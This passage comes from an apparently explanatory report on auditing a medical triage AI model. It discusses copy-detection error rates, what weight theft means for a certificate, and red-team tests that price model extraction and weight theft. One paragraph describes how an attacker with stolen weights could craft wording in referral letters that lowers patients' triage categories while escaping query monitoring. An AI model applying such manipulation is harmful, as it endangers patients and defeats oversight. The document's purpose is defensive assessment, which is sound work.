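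Before relying on any of these methods, an assessor needs to know how often it wrongly identifies a model as a copy, both among unrelated models and among separate products built from the same base model. The rate of missed copies should be broken down by how much the copier changed the model, because a test that works after 50 steps of fine-tuning may fail after 50,000. Even a low error rate matters in a broad search. If a test wrongly flags 1 per cent of models that are not copies, a provider that screens 1,000 such models will flag about ten.

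### What a copy does to a certificate

If someone steals the triage weights, the original's measured error rate on ordinary patients remains valid. The copy falls outside the certificate even if its weights are identical, because nobody has assessed the prompts, filters and software around it, and nobody will tell its users about a fault the provider later discovers. (The same applies to the versions that people make from openly published weights.)

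The theft does weaken any claim about resistance to attack. With a copy, an attacker can privately use an auditor's white-box methods to find wording that lowers a patient's category, then put it into a referral letter. The provider's query monitoring would record only the final letter, not the preparation. An imitation can be used in the same way, but less reliably, because wording that works on the imitation may not work on the original.

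A certificate should therefore state what the assessor assumed an attacker could know. The draft European cybersecurity standard from CEN-CENELEC has a clause on confidentiality testing. If the model's weights are found to have been stolen, the assessor should withdraw any part of the certificate that relies only on tests against attackers without the weights. Results from tests that gave the attacker full access to the weights can stand. For a small model installed at 100 hospitals, it is safer to assume from the start that an attacker has a copy.

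*Frontier AI Auditing* includes model theft among the risks that an audit should cover. The certification contract could also require the provider to report a suspected theft to the assessor within a few days, since the provider otherwise has a reason not to disclose it.

### Putting a price on copying

Assessors could judge extraction defences much better if independent teams tried to defeat them and published what it cost. Carlini and colleagues did this for extracting a model's last layer, and reported the cost in dollars for each model. *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes a bill that would have US authorities issue guidance on the subject, which could include a standard test.

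For the triage model, an organiser could give separate teams $1,000, $10,000 and $100,000 to build an imitation, without warning the provider's monitoring staff. Each team would try once with the defences on and once, on a separate test copy, with them off. Another team would build a triage model from public data without querying the original, because two competent models will agree on many patients even if neither is a copy of the other. The organiser would then compare every team's models with the original on 3,000 new cases.

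The result might read as follows, with invented numbers: "For $10,000, a team built an imitation that agreed with the original on 91 per cent of cases without the defences and 84 per cent with them. A model built without any queries agreed on 82 per cent." A hospital or an insurer could see from this that the defences removed most of the benefit of copying at that price. The published result should omit details that would help copiers.

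In a test of weight theft, teams would try to steal a dummy file of the same size as the weights, stored and protected in the same way, so that nothing of value could be taken. The report would give the money and time each team spent, how far it got, and when the provider noticed. The figures for money and time would apply to teams that had to develop or buy their tools for the job. RAND warns that a state can reuse tools it already has, so it may spend far less on one more attack than the published figure.
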